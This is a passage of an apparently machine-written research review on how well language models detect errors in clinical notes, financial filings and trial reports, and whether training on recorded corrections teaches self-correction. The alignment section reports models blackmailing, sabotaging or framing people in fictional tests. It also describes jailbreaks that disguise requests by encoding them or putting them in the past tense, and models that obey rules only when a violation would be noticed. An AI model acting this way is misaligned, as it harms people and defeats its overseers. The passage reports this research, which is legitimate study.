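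Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes a correct account of a patient's case from a version containing an error. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, did this with 15 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using notes from MEDEC, MedErrBench and a similar Japanese test. Each model saw the notes one at a time and got a pair right only if it flagged the faulty version and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would get about 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

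Their usual scores had looked moderate. F1, a common measure, combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note has an F1 of 0.67 but gets no pairs right. The share of pairs a model gets right can't exceed the share of correct notes it leaves unflagged, so a model with o1-preview's rate of false alarms could get at most 38% of pairs right.

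Zhang and Beheshti also looked at the evidence the models quoted. In one example, the faulty note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection and the correct note gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model could quote the sentence that names the bacterium in both notes and flag both as wrong. In most cases where a model flagged both versions, it had quoted the right sentence from the faulty one. These models seem to have located where an error was likely to be, which they could have learned to do from a standard, but they couldn't determine whether the sentence was true. Quoting the right sentence may also be fairly easy, because a note's diagnosis is an obvious thing to question.

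### Errors that the written criteria leave out

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models catch errors that a rubric does not list. A rubric is a set of written criteria for grading an answer, and medical benchmarks often have a language model do the grading. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 answer medical questions, then had another model insert one error into each answer without reference to the rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug warnings and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the original answers alongside their altered versions. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

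The faulty answers often received the same score as the originals. One gave a dose a hundred times too high, and its score was indistinguishable from the safe answer's. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact that was wrong. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of answers, the researchers removed the criteria about specific facts from very detailed rubrics. On the hardest errors, the share of pairs that tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

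Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but somebody had to anticipate those errors. Looking up facts in outside sources also caught some errors the rubrics missed. Both remedies flagged some of the original answers too.

The grading models may have been able to recognise the overdose, but they considered one criterion at a time and nobody asked them to look for other problems. A person working through a checklist this way could make the same mistake. The result still matters for training because some developers use rubric scores as rewards, and a model trained that way isn't penalised for errors outside the rubric.

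Even when a model is checking for faults of any kind, some are harder to catch than others. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in records of clinical work and measured how well models told the faulty records from sound ones. The models scored 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. Some models seem to have recognised an error without treating it as a reason to flag the record.

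Missing information is a particular problem in AI-written clinical notes, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) suggests. The study also gives reason for caution about scores on planted errors. Its test notes were missing about 1.1 facts each, while real notes from commercial systems were missing 2.0. On the real notes, the models detected more omissions but also raised many more false alarms.

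### Financial filings

Accounting rules are more exact than most medical ones. Companies file reports in a format called XBRL, which attaches a standard label to each figure, and official rules define how the figures relate. A rule might require cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to add up to the total for current assets.

*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,102 items made from real filings, averaging more than 33,000 tokens each. The models had to match figures to accounting concepts, identify how those concepts relate, and check calculations, and they had substantial difficulty with all three. According to *FinVerBench* (2026), the models' accuracy fell by 60–90% when the information was spread over several documents with a layered structure.

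These items mostly test whether a model can apply a listed rule, and even that is hard to measure on its own. A model that picks the wrong figure from a long filing will get the wrong total even if it adds correctly. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) raises this issue about a contest based on the calculation task and uses a program with fixed rules to examine the contest's scoring.

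*FinVerBench* plants errors of known sizes in financial statements to measure how large an error must be before a model detects it, and includes clean statements to measure false alarms. It also describes an earlier study in which models identified errors in financial statements but struggled to explain them or cite the relevant accounting standard. A model may therefore detect that two figures conflict without identifying the rule they break. It may also recite a rule it can't apply.

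An ordinary program could check a rule as exact as the one about current assets. A model would be more useful for faults that no such rule covers. For example, a company might list unsellable inventory at full price, and every total in the filing would still add up. A test of whether the figures agree can't show whether a model would question that price.

### Papers checked against CONSORT

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a report on a randomised trial should include. It should make omissions easier to find, because the checker doesn't have to work out what might be missing. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (Laï-king and Paroubek, 2025) tested models on the version for abstracts. The best combination of model and instructions was right 85% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that models notice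 omissions, since a model that always answered "reported" would also score well if most abstracts met most of the criteria.

The results for full papers were worse. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) found that models could not reliably detect missing information or flawed methods. They often labelled an item "not applicable" when the correct label was "not reported", especially for changes to a trial's methods or outcomes.

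That mistake involves the judgment that a checklist leaves to its user. If a paper mentions no change to the methods, there may have been none, or the authors may have failed to report it. The paper alone may not show which, so a careful checker would compare it with the trial's original protocol. Both studies test whether models can apply listed items. A trial could report every item on the checklist and still have a fault that no item mentions.

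### Teaching a model the rules and how to reason about them

The models in these tests received instructions but no training on the standard in question. Research on training models with written rules mostly concerns how AI systems should behave, such as when they should refuse a request. It addresses whether learning the reasons for a rule helps a model with cases the rule doesn't mention, but it doesn't test whether models can find errors in somebody else's work.

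Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed an early method of this kind. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts it with earlier training, in which developers used safety rules to label good and bad answers but never showed the rules to the model. The model had to work them out from the examples. The new method has four steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
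2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the rules from the requests and fine-tune a model on what remains. It has to learn both the content of the rules and how to reason about them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments for a website without the police tracing them. The trained model, o1, decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. The policy already covers this request, even though the encoding hides it. OpenAI also reports that the method generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. But it compared o1 with models such as GPT-4o, which differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning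 the rules.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Models that learned from plain refusals refused ordinary harmful requests but often answered disguised ones, such as requests in the past tense. Models that learned to reason under written guidelines resisted the disguised requests better. The first group seems to have already had some of the necessary knowledge. When the researchers drew 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if even one answer was safe, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 60%. This scoring is very generous, but the result suggests that the refusal examples had not taught the models to use what they knew.

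### Reasons compared with examples

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional situations where the model could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

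A much smaller dataset worked equally well, although it looked less like the test. In its examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The effect depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the reasons.

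Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They first trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same examples of these preferences. The first model went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The examples fitted both explanations, so they couldn't have taught either model which to adopt. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about human ratings of AI answers, since people can prefer an answer for unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

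Li and colleagues then compared explaining rules with adding more of them. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added reasons, and the third instead added detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations, but the reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules. Similarly, a longer list of drugs would help the hospital in the kidney example, but it would still miss new drugs.

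### Why the explanation may not be what helps

An experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, complicates this account. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, and it then boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training example began with a sentence in which the model said it always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. When they replaced that sentence with a neutral one about the question belonging to a larger set, the figure was still 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to reasons might also come from something else in the added text.

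De la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase behaviour a model had learned from written principles, while leaving its general abilities intact.

Models may learn to recite principles before they learn to act on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of its trained model could describe the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In Anthropic's results, however, how well models recalled the written principles was closely related to how well they behaved.

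Google DeepMind had a problem much like the false alarm about drug E. It tried to teach a model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, using examples that were each reasonable. But the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The training data had too few cases where the right response was to answer without asking for clarification.

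Stories about good behaviour may not be enough either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well and another on documents about systems that chose badly. The first model did better on questions close to the documents, but the two did not differ consistently in more realistic conversations and tasks. The documents described fictional choices rather than a set of principles, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's results.

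*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which applies even when a model has learned a rule and can reason about it. Training can respond only to violations that somebody notices, so a model that always follows the rule will look the same in the training record as one that follows it only when a violation would be noticed. Similarly, an auditor who tests the figures only in files that inspectors are likely to open would have as clean a record as one who tests them in every file.

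## Does training on recorded mistakes and corrections teach correction?

Published papers, judgments and standards mostly leave out the mistakes that people made and fixed while writing them. One remedy is to train models on correction traces, which include both the mistakes and the corrections. Most experiments use number puzzles, Sudoku or school mathematics rather than papers or court rulings, because a computer program can generate unlimited mistakes and corrections for these tasks and check every answer.

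### A puzzle with the dead ends left in

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used a game called Countdown, in which the player combines a few numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 9, and the target is 33. A shortened search might go like this:

1. Add 9 and 6 to get 15. This leaves 2, 5 and 15.
2. Multiply 15 by 2 to get 30. This leaves 5 and 30.
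3. Add them to get 35, or subtract to get 25. Both miss the target.
4. Go back to the original four numbers.
5. Multiply 9 by 5 to get 45. This leaves 2, 6 and 45.
6. Multiply 6 by 2 to get 12. This leaves 12 and 45.
7. Subtract 12 from 45 to get 33.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles. One learned from optimal solutions, which for this puzzle would be steps 5 to 7. The other learned from whole searches, including the dead ends. These searches came from twelve simple strategies and found a solution only 57% of the time, so the second model's training data contained about 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the first.

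The search-trained model still did better, solving 51.27% of puzzles with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.73% for the solution-trained model. It did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it had learned from, but it also had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two arithmetic errors per search. Its searches didn't closely match those of any single strategy.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to abandon a failed attempt and try something else. But a dead end in Countdown is easy to recognise, because the player only has to compare the last number with the target. A reviewer who doubts a paper's conclusion has no known answer to compare it with.

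### When separate attempts work better

A model that writes out a search can try many combinations within one answer, while a model that writes a single solution gets one try. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer by allowing both kinds of model the same amount of computation. Their backtracking model learned from the searches of a program that follows each line of calculation to its end before going back. Their direct model learned only from the correct solutions in those searches. It wrote several separate solutions to each test puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right.

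The direct model consistently outperformed the backtracking model on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. The Sudoku puzzles were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in.

One reason for the reversal is the length of the task. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three calculations, so starting again takes little work. A Sudoku of this kind takes about 60 correct entries, so it makes more sense to keep the good ones and go back only as far as the mistake.

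The quality of the recorded searches also mattered. The program that produced them solved about 98% of the Sudoku puzzles but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles. On Countdown, the backtracking model learned the program's weaknesses. It tended to make the most mistakes on the same puzzles as the program, and enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. The direct model, which had no search to copy, found more efficient strategies. Reinforcement learning later raised the backtracking model's score to nearly 70%, well above the program's.

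Spelling out every step may also have made the backtracking model perform worse. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the training searches, the resulting model did about as well on Countdown as the direct model.

Separate attempts are useful only if somebody can pick out the right one. That is easy in Countdown, but an editor with ten machine-written reviews has no simple way to tell which is correct. The direct model's advantage might therefore disappear in peer review.

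### Putting mistakes into pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether it helps to include mistakes and corrections in a model's training data from the start. They used school-style mathematics problems in which some quantities depend on others. In a much shorter problem of the same type, a shop might have 4 boxes of plums, twice as many boxes of pears, and 3 more boxes of apples than pears. To find the number of boxes of apples, the solver has to work out the pears first.

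Models often go wrong on such problems by starting on a quantity too early, such as the apples before the pears. Ye and colleagues had a program insert false starts like this into correct solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back". The shop solution might become:

- Plums: 4.
- Apples: go back.
- Pears: 4 × 2 = 8.
- Apples: 8 + 3 = 11.

They then compared models trained on the same number of tokens, with and without false starts. The models trained with false starts saw fewer problems, because the false starts took up some of the tokens, but they were more accurate, especially on problems longer than any in their training. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On one set of problems that needed 23, models trained without false starts were 78% accurate and those trained with them were 94% accurate. For the 94% result, each step in the training data had a 50% chance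 of beginning with a false start.

Training on recorded mistakes and corrections mostly didn't teach models to make more mistakes. A model whose training data had a 20% chance of a false start at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Those corrections could account for much of its improvement, but the training may also have taught it to avoid false starts.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether detecting mistakes is enough to correct them. They trained a small detector on the internal states of a model that had seen only correct solutions. The detector could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Whenever it signalled a mistake, the model deleted the sentence and tried again. On another set of 23-operation problems, this raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on false starts and corrections raised it to 95%.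 Even a perfect detector, with up to 50 new tries per solution, raised it only to about 87%. Evidently, a model can still fail to find the right step after its mistake has been detected.

The skill was hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on the false starts and corrections with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy did not improve significantly with any of the settings they tried. Updating all the weights worked if there was enough data, but that is close to continuing the pretraining. They conclude that developers should put corrections into pretraining rather than leave them for fine-tuning.

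That advice is based on artificial problems with simple arithmetic and one main kind of mistake. Ordinary pretraining data also happens to include some corrections, for example in forum discussions and software revision histories.

### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They borrowed their method from self-driving cars. A program trained only on good driving had let the car drift gradually until it straddled the edge of its lane, because the training data had few examples of how to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back.

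Wu and colleagues did the equivalent with worked solutions, replacing a correct step with three new ones:

1. A wrong step, such as a sum with a mistake in the carried digit.
2. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The original correct step.

The training rewarded the model for predicting the second and third steps but not the wrong step, so that it wouldn't learn to make the error. One in five solutions contained one to four inserted errors, and the rest were correct.

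The experiment used three small models, from Alibaba, Google and Meta, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. For each task, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct solutions only and another on the mixture with inserted errors.

The inserted errors raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. In Sudoku, they raised it by about 10 points for the Alibaba and Meta models but not at all for Google's.

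To find out why, they tested whether the models trained on inserted errors could recognise a mistake. They cut off a solution just after its first error and had the model continue. Some errors came from the program that had made the training data, and others came from the copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The copy's errors aren't strictly on-policy, but they are much closer to the model's own mistakes. The table shows the percentage of errors after which the model wrote that it had made a mistake, for three of the six combinations of model and task.

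| | Inserted errors | Sister model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |
| Google's Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |

Recognising a mistake often didn't lead to a correction. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its sister model's multiplication errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong step.

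A mismatch between inserted and real errors does not seem to explain Gemma 3's fall from 83% to 20% in multiplication, because the program that inserted errors could produce almost all of the real ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication solutions with errors from each sister model. For each error, they had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the same step and looked for an exact match. They found one for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 96.0% of those by Meta's Llama 3.2 and 99.0% of Gemma 3's. They did not report this check for Sudoku, where the fall from 94% to 8% occurred.

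They also considered whether checking a step might be as hard as doing it. This is plausible for multiplication, but a number in Sudoku is easy to check against its row, column and box, and the drop was at least as severe in Sudoku.

### Why a complete list of errors is not enough

Recorded corrections may be missing the situation in which the error occurs. Suppose a model has to add the first two figures in the draft of the nurses' table, 38 and 27. If it adds reliably, an inserted answer of 55 conflicts with the 65 it would have calculated. A model that tends to drop the carried digit would calculate 55 itself, so its own working wouldn't conflict with the wrong answer. Both models could have seen "38 + 27 = 55" corrected in training, but the second has to learn to distrust a calculation that it would repeat.

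Two findings from the school-style mathematics problems fit this explanation. An earlier paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that many of a model's mistakes were systematic. They came from wrong information in its internal states rather than from chance in word choice, and researchers could detect some of them before the model had written its first step. Ye and colleagues' detector was right 99% of the time overall, but it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes from the internal states.

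The positive results didn't depend as much on this ability. In Countdown, a failed attempt ends with a number that differs from the target, so a model can abandon it even if it treats every calculation as correct. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the main mistake was choosing a quantity too early, and the inserted mistakes were of the same kind. Their models also learned from false starts throughout pretraining, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for 10,000 steps of four examples each.

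The studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues reported how many problems their models solved, not how many of a sister model's errors they recognised. Two of Wu and colleagues' models also improved at Sudoku when measured by problems solved. Training on corrections can therefore help a model solve more problems even if it still misses most of its own errors.

The discouraging results mainly concern models checking their own work, whereas a peer reviewer reads other people's papers. Wu and colleagues' models became good at recognising errors that a program had inserted, but these were the same kinds of error as in their training. Unlike the program, researchers make mistakes for reasons such as misunderstanding a statistical test, and a model that shares the misunderstanding may miss the mistake however many corrected papers it has read.

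### How one mistake leads to others

The drifting car is an example of compounding error, which researchers on imitation learning have studied mathematically. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how badly a learner can do if it trains only on an expert's behaviour. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

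learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the learner's chance of a wrong step in the situations the expert meets. Each step costs between 0 and 1.

The T² comes from multiplying the chance of a mistake by the number of steps it could affect. With T steps and a chance ε of going wrong at each one, the chance of ever leaving the expert's path is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in situations its training never covered and could get every remaining step wrong, for at most T wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε. With 100 steps and a 0.1% chance of error at each, this limit is 10. If no mistake affected any later step, the expected number would be only 0.1.

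These are upper limits, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that the extra cost can never exceed the length of the task. But the cost can grow with the square of the length. Suppose a program watches a series of coin tosses and reports after each one whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, relying on its own previous answer. One slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. A formula from Ross and colleagues applies to tasks like this, and with the same 100 steps and 0.1% chance of error, it gives an average of about 4.7 wrong answers.

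The remedy is to train the learner in the situations it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues' method, called DAgger, has four steps:

1. Train the learner on examples from the expert.
2. Let the learner attempt the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

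The corresponding limit is

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε

where ε is now the chance of a wrong step in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the same figures give 3 × 100 × 0.001, or 0.3 wrong steps instead of 10. The two values of ε needn't be equal, however, and a learner may well make more errors in its own situations than in the expert's.

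The advantage also depends on mistakes being recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) says that DAgger replaces the squared term with one proportional to the length of the task, T, if the learner can recover from mistakes. If one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also concludes that methods of this kind can't beat plain imitation in the worst case.

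Mistakes in writing are usually recoverable. If a model reviewing the nurses' paper writes that the percentages sum to 100, it can correct the total to 104 in the next sentence, and an expert could easily write that correction. To apply DAgger, experienced reviewers would read the model's own unfinished reviews and write what should come next. An archive of published reviews can't supply these continuations, because it contains only the situations that human reviewers got into.

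The theory doesn't fully explain Wu and colleagues' result. They gave their models many examples of recovery, and in multiplication the program that inserted errors could produce almost all the errors the sister models made. The inserted errors may have occurred in different places from the sister models' errors, which would matter because the theory defines a situation as all the information available to the learner, not just the latest wrong step.

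### Training on a model's own failures

An exact checking program can do part of the expert's job. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on correct solutions. They then let it continue from various points in those solutions while a program checked each step. Each failed attempt became a training example where the right response was to return to the point where the attempt had gone wrong and give the reason. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and the successful attempts, then repeated the process.

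Their clearest test was a kind of maze. The model saw only the moves available from its current position, so a reasonable choice could lead to a dead end several moves later. A model with 600 million parameters solved 3.8% of the mazes after training on correct routes and 76.5% after training that included its own failures. A large difference isn't surprising, since a player who can't see ahead has to be able to turn back. The maze also showed the model when it had reached a dead end, so the test mainly measured how well it chose where to return to. When the model went back, it chose exactly the right place 47.7% of the time.

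The comparison is more useful for Sudoku, where Beresnev and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original 4-billion-parameter model once on all the data that the repeated process had collected. The failures in that data were therefore not the fresh copy's own. The table shows the percentage of four-by-four puzzles solved.

| | Correct solutions only | Fresh copy, trained once | Repeated process |
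|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed difficulty | 65 | 69 | 82 |
| Hardest puzzles | 48 | 56 | 66 |

Most of the improvement on the mixed puzzles required the repeated process. This is consistent with models learning more from their own mistakes than from another model's, but the order and amount of training also differed. The result also depended on how the model chose which attempts to extend. With a different method, the repeated process still scored higher than the fresh copy on the mixed puzzles, 81% to 74%, but on the hardest ones it scored 54% and the fresh copy 55%.

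When Beresnev and colleagues tripled the amount of training on failed attempts, the model got better at choosing where to go back to, but usually solved fewer of the mixed puzzles. Leaving the model a short note about what had failed did help, presumably because without one it can go back and make the same mistake again.

Another test was a planning task in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The success rate rose from 29% to 50% in the paper's detailed results, but its summary gives a gain of only 13 points. Across three runs, the model trained on its own failures solved nearly 700 tasks that the other model didn't. Going back helped in only a little over 11% of these, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as seeing more examples of successful plans.

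All these tasks have exact rules, so a program can label every failure correctly. No existing program can do this for a scientific argument or a court ruling. A human expert or another model would have to judge where the reasoning went wrong, and any errors in those judgments would enter the training data.

### Does the content of the correction matter?

A model might improve after this kind of training without learning anything from the errors themselves, since it may benefit from extra practice with the format or from being told to try again. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applied this idea to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes code, with preregistered hypotheses and thresholds.

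İşcan trained a small set of added weights on 1,964 examples, each pairing a programming task and a failed program with a description of what had gone wrong. As a placebo, İşcan trained a second set of added weights on the same descriptions, shuffled between tasks. These examples looked the same, but a program for sorting names might now be paired with a description of a failure on negative numbers.

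Each version of the model had four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks. If the first two attempts failed, it saw its previous program and a description of the error on later attempts. The version trained on real errors and the model with no added weights each solved 8 tasks. The version trained on shuffled errors solved 10.

The study gives no sign that the content of the errors helped, but it can't show that the content is useless. It used only 40 tasks and was designed to detect a difference of at least four, and İşcan says the results are not evidence that the versions are equally good. A task counted as "solved" if the program passed just the visible tests, because İşcan had planned to run the hidden ones only if the first results were positive. Training only a small set of added weights may also partly explain the result, since Ye and colleagues couldn't teach correction by similar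 means.

Ye and colleagues' much larger experiments compared genuine false starts with fake ones. Each fake was a random later step from the correct solution, placed too early and followed by the marker to go back. Some fakes weren't mistakes, because the solver could already have done that step. Pretraining on the fakes worked nearly as well as pretraining on genuine false starts. Ye and colleagues think the fakes teach a model not to skip steps. If so, some of the benefit of recorded corrections may come from learning to work in the right order, which helps a model avoid errors but doesn't teach it to find them in someone else's work.

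## Can models find and fix their own errors without outside help?

A model correcting its own work has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. The draft of the nurses' table shows that these are separate abilities. A model with just the table could notice an error by adding up the four percentages, but the total wouldn't show which one is wrong, and only the survey data could supply the right figure.

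In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without outside feedback or tools. Typically, the model answers a question, is told to review its answer, and answers again. Most studies of it use mathematics or logic puzzles, where the question contains everything the model needs to correct its answer.

### Early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models' answers usually got worse when the models reviewed them. All four models tested became less accurate on both school mathematics and common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

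When told to look for problems in its answers to math questions, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often made a right one wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The instruction itself may also have pushed them away from good answers.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake in each, if there was one. In one solution, the model leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. Human annotators almost always agreed on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models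 tested, correctly located the mistake or said there was none 52.9% of the time.

Tyen and colleagues then had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step until it differed from the original, and continue from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Rewriting a randomly chosen step fixed only 5% to 22%. Knowing the location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so finding the mistake was not the only difficulty.

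### How correct answers leaked into the tests

Some earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many of the tests were unfair. In some, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

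Even random guessing looks like self-correction under those conditions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. A program tells it which 30 answers are wrong, and for each one it picks at random from the three remaining options. On average it gets 10 more right and loses none, so its score rises to 80%, though it found none of the errors itself. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this kind of help on the common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% instead of falling.

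Other studies gave the model poor instructions for its first attempt and better ones for the revision. In one study, the model had to write text containing a given set of words, and revision raised its score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first request, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Revision also takes more computation than a single answer. In one popular method, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Huang and colleagues found that this method was 83.0% accurate in mathematics with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent answers was 88.2% accurate.

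Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually revise an answer if they had reliable feedback, but they had trouble producing it themselves. Self-correction did work on some tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model that has listed politicians born in New York, for example, can check each name separately.

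### The same mistake, from the model or from a user

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by showing models the same mistake in two ways. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, it appears as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

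blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

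Adding the word "Wait" after an error attributed to the model reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

The blind spot may depend more on where the mistake appears than on whose mistake it is. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model is starting a new reply, but when it is in the model's own output, the model seems to have just finished a reply and can stop. The effect of "Wait" fits this explanation, since a reply can't easily end on that word. Tsui acknowledges that the study's design can't separate the effects of where the mistake appears and whose it is.

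Tsui attributes the blind spot to a shortage of corrections in the text used for fine-tuning. In several ordinary datasets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. These counts are a crude measure of correction, because the words have other uses and reasoning models write at length.

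A training experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Tsui trained only a small set of added weights, as Ye and colleagues did when they tried and failed to teach correction after pretraining. Tsui's attempt may have worked because Llama could already correct many of these errors when a user made them, so the training only had to get it to do the same with its own.

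These results mostly concern planted errors. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have caught at least that share in their own work, but may not have known the right answers for the rest. In Wu and colleagues' study, models likewise recognised planted errors much better than a related model's real ones. The blind spot therefore probably explains only some of the mistakes that models leave uncorrected in ordinary use.

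### Why stored corrections failed

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to make two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did. In one example, the model first gave the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1, then corrected it to 3.

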